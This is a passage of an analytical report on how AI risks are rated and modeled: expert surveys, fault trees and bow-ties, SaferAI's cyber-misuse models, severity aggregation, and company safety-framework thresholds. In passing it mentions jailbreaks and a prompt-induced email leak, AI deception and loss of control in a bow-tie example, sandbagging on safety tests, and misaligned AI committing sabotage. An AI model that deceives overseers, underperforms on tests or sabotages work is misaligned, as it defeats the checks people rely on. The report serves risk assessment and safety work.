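Experts rating a cause can include harms that another entry also covers or leave them out. Either approach is reasonable if everyone uses it, but when experts mix them, a cause can rank high or low depending on who is on its panel. Saeri and colleagues could have avoided this by telling experts which approach to use. Including those harms would show how much damage each cause contributes to, but nobody could add up the ratings without counting some harms more than once. If experts had left them out, most of the causes would have dropped down the list, even though fixing one might reduce many risks at once.

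Separate panels make it harder to compare any two risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subfields, and that some subfields may attract more worried people than others. A difference between two risks' ratings could therefore come from differences between the panels. The study's data are public, so another researcher could check this for any pair of risks by using only the experts who rated both. For the smaller panels, that might leave too few people to draw firm conclusions.

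### Equal levels for unequal harms

Rating different risks on one scale requires deciding which harms are equally bad. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a data breach that affects 2 million people is "severe", the same level as an event that kills hundreds of thousands. The top level groups "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, with 1 million deaths, but they say it might be closer to 100 million. They adapted existing scales and tested the result on six experts, but they think agreeing on equivalent harms would take a separate Delphi study.

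The instruction to use the highest level makes these differences more important. A company that leaks the records of 2 million customers has caused severe harm even if nobody loses any money. The instruction also favors broad risks. Suppose a narrow risk can cause only financial loss, with a 5% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. If a broader risk has the same 5% chance in each of four independent kinds of harm, its chance of reaching that level in at least one is 18.5%. A risk may therefore be rated higher partly because it can cause harm in more columns.

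The financial thresholds also caused problems. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but testers found this too low because some risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but left the severe level ending at $10 billion, so losses between the two fit no level. One expert asked which level to choose for such a loss. They had considered adding a sixth level but thought the extra effort for experts would outweigh the gain in precision.

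Some comments treat losses of $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) as the threshold for a catastrophe. One expert wrote that scams using AI already exceed it. On that reading, many separate frauds add up to a catastrophe that has already begun. An expert who thought of a catastrophe as one enormous event would rate fraud much lower, even if both expected criminals to steal the same amount. Experts should have been told whether to add up losses over the whole period.

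The experts also needed to know whether to subtract benefits. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lose a year's pay, the loss is $100 billion, and that this could happen in a future that is good for society overall. The same problem arises with harms that would have occurred without AI. One expert on unequal performance described a medical formula that underestimates kidney disease in some groups of patients, so that some of them die waiting for a transplant. Whether the formula caused those deaths depends on what doctors would have used instead.

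The number of levels may also have affected the answers through the pull toward equal shares, which are 20% each with five levels. If that pull has a weight of 0.2, an expert who believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance will state 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The experts may believe that, but a small pull toward equal shares would produce much the same result. Giving half of the experts a scale that splits the lower levels more finely would help to distinguish these two explanations.

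There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the percentages. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts specialize in AI risk, not forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so much of the gap between these estimates and the survey's may come from the definition. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, but a factor of ten would allow a stated figure of 20% when the true figure is 2%.

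If all the panels exaggerate by a similar amount, the order of the risks could still be right. The claim that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual is less reliable. The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warns that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

### Slow harms and a five-year limit

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year limit because experts could still draw on current trends, while AI might change substantially within that time. They rejected a limit of 10 to 15 years as too uncertain. The five-year limit suits cyberattacks better than slow harms, because experts had to leave out any damage after 2030.

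One expert who commented on AI welfare (the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer or have rights) thought catastrophically bad decisions on the subject were reasonably likely in the 2030s but expected resistance for the next 5 to 10 years. A rating that only covers the period up to 2030 leaves out most of that concern. The scale also had no column for harm to AI systems. The paper leaves this risk out of its main charts and asks readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

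The study has no entry for gradual disempowerment. The closest is loss of human agency and autonomy. One expert gave that entry a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in". Parts of the hypothesis also fit under power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and the devaluation of human effort, so no single rating covers all of it.

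The scale may lead experts to underrate slow harms, even within the five years. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so. For example, a million deaths from an engineered disease is a familiar idea, but a catastrophic loss of human agency is harder to imagine, and the scale describes such losses only indirectly, through rights and democracy.

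### Why the categories stayed broad

The paper acknowledges that its categories hide important differences. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes both national programs to build autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. A developer can reduce individual misuse by improving its safeguards against jailbreaks, but those safeguards may make no difference to a government that builds its own systems. The category's single rating doesn't show how much of the danger comes from governments and how much from individuals.

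They did not split the categories because doing so would have created too much work. For each risk, an expert also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it. That made 28 ratings per risk, or about 240 for a typical expert, not counting the division of points. With three times as many categories, the total would have been about 700.

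This is a good reason for a limit but doesn't show that 24 is the right number. Half of the 28 ratings concerned industries, and a study focused mainly on severity could drop those and use the time to split the broadest entries. Saeri and colleagues suggest that later studies look for differences within the highest-priority risks. That would keep the work manageable, though it could miss a very dangerous narrow risk inside a category with a middling average. It could help to begin with a short question asking experts which scenario in each category worries them most.

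### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks that have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and concluding that some catastrophe is almost certain. They didn't ask experts for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect catastrophes from different risks to be correlated.

The individual probabilities set only loose limits on the combined one. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities of n risks, then

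max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The lower limit applies when every other risk occurs only if the most likely one does. The upper limit applies when the risks overlap as little as possible. If they are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another, the answer is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 18 risks at exactly 10% each, the possible answers run from 10% to 100%.

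| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 10% |
| They share a common cause, as in the example below | 49% |
| They are independent | 85% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% |

To model the common cause, suppose there is a 20% chance that efforts to make AI safe fail badly. If they do, each risk has a 40% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the catastrophes now tend to happen in the same futures. Most accounts of AI risk describe something closer to this than to independence, since a weak regulator or a race between developers would make many things worse at once.

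Overlapping definitions also reduce the total, because a biological attack that belongs under two entries is still one event, even if more than one panel counts it. Taken at face value, the published figures imply that the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or from weapons and cyberattacks is between 21.5% and 42.5%. It would be about 38% if the two were independent, but they can't be, because some events count toward both.

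If that panel is right, the same figures raise the lower limit for the whole list to 21.5%, because a catastrophe of any kind must be at least as likely as one from dangerous capabilities. Narrowing the range further would require asking experts directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe and, for a few important pairs of risks, how likely one is if the other happens. Their answers might contradict the 24 separate ratings, which would also be useful to know.

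### Ratings compared with experts' main concerns

All 272 experts also saw the full list and chose up to three risks whose potential harm over the same five years concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). No single concern dominated, since the most common choice was picked about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if every expert had chosen three risks at random.

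Some risks rank very differently on the two questions. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI was 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice different risks outside their own subject, or may care about things that the scale doesn't capture. The comments support the second explanation, because some experts cited irreversibility or the time left to act, and neither has a clear place on the severity scale. One expert chose overreliance because it develops silently and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it, and deliberately left out risks that people would probably fix soon. Another chose loss of human agency because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes come later.

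For a funder, the list of concerns may be more useful in this respect, since money has to arrive before a harm becomes permanent. But the choices reflect an unrecorded mix of severity, neglect and personal interest. They also depend on how finely the compilers divided the subject, because similar entries compete for the same three choices. An expert worried about propaganda could pick disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both. The share of experts who picked at least one of the two is between 22.1% and 43.7%, using the same limits as before. For the pair of weapons and dangerous capabilities, it is between 26.8% and 48.4%. If each pair were a single entry, either could have ranked first.

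### AI among all global risks

The same choices arise in surveys that cover more than AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 global risks, including wars, inflation and extreme weather, using a survey of more than 1,300 experts. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over two years and 5th over ten. According to the report, this is the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation falls from 2nd to 4th, and cyber insecurity ranks 6th over two years.

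A risk can move up the ranking just because other risks fall. Geoeconomic confrontation, such as the use of tariffs and sanctions as weapons, falls from 1st to 19th, which moves many other risks up a place. But AI also has one of the largest increases in severity score, so respondents expect its effects to get worse.

The AI entry overlaps with others on the list, some of which are harms that AI makes worse. The World Economic Forum thinks respondents may see AI risks as distant or as "a segment of other more current risks", such as armed conflict or misinformation. Someone who fears AI-written propaganda could rate misinformation as very severe and AI as mild. AI's 30th place is therefore weak evidence that experts expect little harm from it by 2028.

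AI ranked much higher, at 8th, when respondents to the same survey chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, although only 4% chose it. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank on that kind of question, while a severity score also counts everyone who thinks the risk is minor. A government that wants to know how worried experts are about AI in the near term could cite either 8th place or 30th from this survey, so it would first need to decide whether it cares more about the average opinion or about a worried minority.

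## Connecting narrow findings to broad hazards in one model

Surveys rate each risk separately, even when one is a cause of another. Risk modelers instead draw the causal links between risks and estimate how likely each path to harm is. In such a model, a class of jailbreaks appears as one possible cause of a mass-casualty attack, so the two aren't ranked against each other. An analyst can then work out how much of the broad risk depends on the narrow one.

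### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree for calculating risk starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate requires all of them to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

Suppose the top event is a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital. The attackers need working malware AND a way into the network AND a way to destroy the backups. They could get the malware from a jailbroken commercial model OR an open-weight model OR a human programmer. The jailbreak class is therefore two levels below the attack.

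An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a criminal obtaining malware from a jailbroken model, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. For example, the hospital's antivirus software might have a 20% chance of missing the malware. If it does, the network barriers might have a 30% chance of failing, and if they fail too, the backups might have a 10% chance of failing. The path on which all three fail would then have a probability of 0.6%. The other paths end in smaller losses or none.

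Both methods come from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety in the United States.

A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left, an event tree of its consequences on the right, and safeguards on both sides. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a person losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Deceptive behavior by the AI is among the causes, and testing for abnormal behavior is a safeguard against them. The consequences include the agent acquiring new resources, and a coordinated international shutdown could limit the damage.

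In a bow-tie diagram, the position of a narrow item depends on which event the analyst puts in the center. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, suggests a bow-tie centered on users bypassing a model's safeguards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) centers one on an AI explaining how to make biological weapons. A jailbreak is the critical event in the first diagram and would be a cause in the second. Analysts can join the diagrams because a consequence in the first is the critical event in the second, but they shouldn't rank the two critical events against each other.

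Bow-ties are quick to draw, and people without training in risk analysis can use them. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents each chose a risk they had tried to reduce and filled in its causes, consequences and controls. But *Risk assessment at AGI companies* says that bow-ties can oversimplify and often only record what people already know.

Fault trees can also include background conditions. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree to model a very broad hazard, a catastrophe caused by AI far more capable than people. Its nodes include events, such as an attempt to build an AI that could improve itself, and conditions, such as whether the technology to keep the AI safe exists.

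### How much of a broad risk involves one jailbreak class

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a mass-harm misuse event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people, is 0.2% a year. A jailbreak class figures in 40% of the routes to such an event, weighted by how likely each route is. Its share of the yearly risk is then

0.4 × 0.2% = 0.08%

or 1 in 1,250. The weighting is important, because a jailbreak could figure in four routes out of ten that are all extremely unlikely.

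The table divides the 0.2% among four routes that don't overlap. Each needs an AI model and a way to get dangerous materials.

| Route | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Jailbroken commercial model and careless supplier | 0.05% |
| Jailbroken commercial model and laboratory insider | 0.03% |
| Open-weight model and careless supplier | 0.08% |
| Open-weight model and laboratory insider | 0.04% |

Adding up the routes that involve each item gives its share.

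| Item | Chance of an event that involves it | Share of the risk | Share if each route's items split the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak class | 0.08% | 40% | 20% |
| Open-weight model | 0.12% | 60% | 30% |
| Careless supplier | 0.13% | 65% | 32.5% |
| Laboratory insider | 0.07% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Total | 0.40% | 200% | 100% |

The shares add up to 200% because every route needs two of the items and so counts toward both. In general, if route r has probability pᵣ and involves nᵣ of the listed items, and P is the probability of the top event, then

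sum of the shares = Σ (pᵣ / P) × nᵣ

which is the average number of listed items per route. A total above 100% is therefore not a mistake, but nobody should present such shares as slices of a pie chart.

Splitting the credit for each route equally among its items makes the shares add up to 100%, but the result depends on how finely the modeler describes the routes. Suppose the modeler replaces "careless supplier" with two items that must both occur, failure to check the customer and failure to check the order. The routes through a supplier now have three items each, and the jailbreak's share of the credit falls from 20% to 16%. Its share of the risk is still 40%, so share of risk is the better figure for comparing mechanisms.

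Fixing the jailbreak could remove at most this 0.08% from the risk, if nothing else changes. The reduction would be smaller if some attackers switched to another model. The same jailbreak class may also contribute to fraud or ransomware, so a team deciding whether to fix it should add up its contribution to expected harm across all hazards.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers combine such trees with numerical estimates in a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI systems. This version comes with a spreadsheet that guides assessors.

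Assessors go through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they consider what would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the conditions they would require.

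For each path, they choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands to exact probabilities, which would suggest more precision than anyone has about unprecedented events. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

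Assessors can estimate the likelihood by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of steps, as in the estimate for gradual disempowerment. Here the steps are that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

A narrow test result can be evidence for one step on the path to a broad hazard. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and the assessor uses this as partial evidence of an attacker's chance of getting past the model's safeguards. Suppose the assessor also estimates a 5% chance that somebody tries this in a given year, and a 1% chance that success leads to mass harm. The whole path then has a probability of 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

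However, an attacker can usually try more than once. With ten independent attempts, the chance of getting past the filter at least once is 97%, and the probability of the whole path is more than three times as high as with one attempt. Before assessors use a tester's success rate in a model, they therefore need to know how many attempts an attacker could make.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many hazards in little depth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This breadth suits a search for neglected hazards but makes the results less useful for deciding between two specific fixes. They expect the risk levels to be imprecise and not perfectly reproducible. When they described the spreadsheet, it was an early version in initial user testing.

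### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

The research organization SaferAI went into more depth on a single subject. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, in six steps:

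1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack method could give hundreds of scenarios. The team kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. **Break each scenario into parts.** The parts are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The sources include crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model.
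4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The team used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks for AI models.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts estimated how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and calculated the yearly damage each time.

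The basic calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the annual damage triples to $30 million.

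The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as entering a network and moving through it. Some steps can be done with several techniques, whose chances of success the models combine in three ways. Suppose one technique works 30% of the time and another 40%, independently. If the attacker needs both, the step succeeds 12% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 58% of the time. If the attacker can try only one, the chance is between 30% and 40%, depending on which they choose. The last case matters for AI misuse because a criminal with time for only one approach gains less from having many to choose from.

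The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different experts, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

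In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. AI models have improved considerably since 2025, so the hypothetical AI is probably closer to what attackers could use today.

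In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected damage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which included a small chance of very large losses. Leaving out those losses lowers the average even if the typical attack stays the same, so these two results are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

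The results differed greatly depending on whether human or simulated experts made the estimates. In the ransomware scenario that both groups rated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, though they think the models can help compare priorities.

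They also used Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among factors that work together, to calculate how much each part contributed to the change in damage. Because the four parts multiply, the method compares the logarithms of their increases. In the invented example, the doubling of attackers gets log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the credit, and the higher success rate gets 37%. No single part was the main cause across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

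These risk models do not yet include jailbreak classes. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's abilities, because determined attackers could get around most safeguards in 2025. That assumption is less accurate for an AI model such as Fable 5, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks in 2026, although attackers can still use open-weight models.

They suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as another factor. It should apply only to the damage that AI adds, because attackers can cause the rest without it. In the invented example, attackers cause $10 million of damage a year without AI, and AI adds $20 million. If the chance of access is 60%, expected damage is $10 million + 0.6 × $20 million = $22 million a year. Fixing a jailbreak class that lowers the chance of access to 50% would reduce this to $20 million, preventing $2 million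 of damage a year. A developer would need this figure to compare the fix with other uses of its money.

### Sum, mean or peak

Assessors who have rated many narrow items often want one rating for the category that contains them. They can take the sum, the mean or the highest rating.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a risk by its peak severity score. In their main example, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had email addresses in its context and could reveal them to another person. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt included no examples of such a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, these results scored 1, 4 and 5. The peak was 5, so the risk got an E, the worst grade.

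The table compares this result with two invented categories.

| Category and severities | Sum | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email leaks: 1, 4, 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Invented category A: eleven checks at 1, one at 5 | 16 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Invented category B: 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 3 |

Category A is the worst by sum and the best by mean, and it ties for worst by peak. The mean almost completely hides its one severe result. If that result is a prompt that makes a model reveal medical records, an attacker will use that prompt and ignore the eleven that don't work. The peak is therefore a reasonable choice for finding the weakest point. The mean is better for assessing accidents, as long as each check represents an equally common kind of use.

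The peak has a different fault, because it tends to give worse scores to categories with more checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a severity of 5, the chance that a category gets an E is 27% with three checks, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. A risk that auditors have studied closely can therefore look more dangerous than a neglected one, even if the system handles both equally well.

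Galdon Clavell and colleagues preserve more information by adding a label that describes the pattern. The email leaks are "systemic" because two of the three checks scored at least 3. This label would help distinguish the email leaks from category A, but it doesn't correct for the number of checks. To compare categories fairly, auditors could plan the same number of checks for each, or publish the number of checks next to the grade.

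Wisakanto and colleagues also report the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a severe one. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses the highest estimate. This guards against underestimation, but a larger team tends to give higher ratings because it is more likely to include someone with an extreme view.

Splitting a hazard has the opposite effect when likelihoods are combined by taking the highest one. It lowers the result, because each narrower scenario is less likely than the whole hazard. The probabilities of scenarios that don't overlap should therefore be added. If the scenarios overlap, their probabilities give only upper and lower bounds on the combined probability, as described for the expert survey.

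Analysts can also add up expected damage, provided they don't count any loss twice. SaferAI's model of criminals who sell stolen passwords includes the damage from ransomware attacks that use those passwords, so adding its estimate to a total for all ransomware would count that damage again. Severity levels shouldn't be added because, like the jailbreak scores, they only rank findings.

### Loops, missing routes and attackers who adapt

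Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the open problems in this kind of modeling and published the results in September 2026. Several of them, including Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, build such models, so the paper contains both criticisms and the modelers' replies.

One criticism is that the models handle feedback badly. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each item depends on the items with arrows pointing to it. Krystal Jackson and others have proposed larger networks that also include defenses. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent the reinforcement step in gradual disempowerment.

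Modelers can replace a loop with a series of dates, so that the economy in 2030 affects the state in 2031, which affects the economy in 2032, but they then need many more estimates. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination, and an item with ten needs 1,024. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labor market. Gradual disempowerment is one of these risks, so the stepwise estimates in the earlier section are still more practical.

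Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover such effects by giving assessors a list of ways in which harm can spread, such as small harms accumulating or many organizations making the same mistake. In one of their examples, hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models with the same bias, and doctors then adapt their practice to the models. The list helps assessors notice such a path, but they usually still need expert judgment to estimate its probability.

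Even without loops, the steps in a model may be related. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if the same ability decides both. A model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that could be related, and one with 10 parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. SaferAI partly addresses this by asking experts to estimate the chance of each step given the AI's benchmark score and the success of the previous step.

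The number of possible relationships is an argument against very detailed models. Murray and colleagues note that narrow steps are easier to match to tests and show where a safeguard would help. But experts who estimate a broad step can draw on everything they know about how often it succeeds, while a modeler who splits it may leave out some of the ways it could happen. Murray and colleagues' rule is to stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step, and to keep a step whole if there are data on its outcome but not on how it comes about. Many workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify more complex models.

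Routes that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Leaving them out makes the total a lower bound, as with the chain for gradual disempowerment, and can make the shares wrong. If the invented misuse example had left out a route that has a 0.1% chance and doesn't involve a jailbreak, the correct total would be 0.3% instead of 0.2%. The jailbreak would still contribute 0.08%, but its share would be 27% instead of 40%.

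New kinds of attack are a problem for SaferAI's method because it usually starts from the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If this never happens today, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of attacks directly, with no past cases to guide them.

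According to Jackson and colleagues, a lower bound can still help to identify the main known routes and compare safeguards, but it is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. A developer could therefore use an incomplete model to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, but most models describe a single moment. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A model that includes encryption as a required step would miss those attacks. SaferAI leaves new AI-based defenses out of its models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, the estimates will be too high.

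Modelers could add these responses to the model, simulate many attackers and defenders who react to one another, or keep the model simple and replace it often. The last option is the easiest to explain to decision-makers, but workshop participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much damage they prevent, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or benchmarks, since they could then share the same errors.

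Nobody can check the estimates for catastrophes against past catastrophes of the same kind, so modelers have to test the parts of a model separately. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging for the estimates of risk without AI, but the test involved only one reviewer and didn't cover the estimates of how much risk AI adds.

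## Deciding which risks get thresholds and legal duties

Models of whole risks are still too rough for developers to use in setting limits on what they build. Large AI companies instead publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such frameworks and lists thresholds first among the elements they share. How companies and lawmakers choose which hazards get thresholds matters because crossing a threshold can stop a training run, while a hazard without one may get only a research project or no response at all.

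### What is on the companies' lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
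- **Net new:** the same people couldn't achieve the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI thinks that three capabilities meet its criteria for Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

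OpenAI studies five more capabilities, called Research Categories, without setting thresholds for them. These capabilities could contribute to harm in different ways. The list includes nuclear and radiological capabilities because they could lead directly to severe harm, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use, because it could hide other dangers.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the same three Tracked Categories.

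Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has no comparable set of tests. It covers "catastrophic risks", which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe how it chose the risks to assess. The policy has four thresholds: AI that helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to make new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of these thresholds covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks covers only cyberattacks.

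Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from what it calls the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that in April 2026 it added a second type, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April update also merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. Such a merger shortens the list of domains but does not eliminate any hazards.

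### How specific the thresholds are

A threshold is usually much narrower than the name of the category it belongs to. The table summarizes six of them.

| Threshold | Who or what acts | What they can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | People with basic technical training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | A model with tools | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and run new kinds of attack | No stated date |
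| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A model | Do AI research better than people, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Make a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | AI of 2023 |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | AI systems that people rely on heavily | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | No stated date |
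| Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic's models | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress | The fastest progress without much help from AI |

Most of these entries specify an actor, a means and a type of harm, which makes them fairly narrow, but they still contain unquantified terms. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" assistance, and its Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many" systems. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An internal group of company leaders then weighs those scores with other evidence, so the result can depend on their judgment.

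The dates in the last column are useful because a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids the risk creep that can affect Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks.

Two companies can also set very different limits for the same hazard. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its example, developers use 3 times as much computing power in a year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. OpenAI's measure of speed is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months. If that lasted a year, effective computing power in Anthropic's example would grow by a factor of about 59,000. A company whose progress became three times as fast because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's measure of speed, though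 it might still meet OpenAI's alternative test of a superhuman AI researcher.

### What happens when a model reaches one

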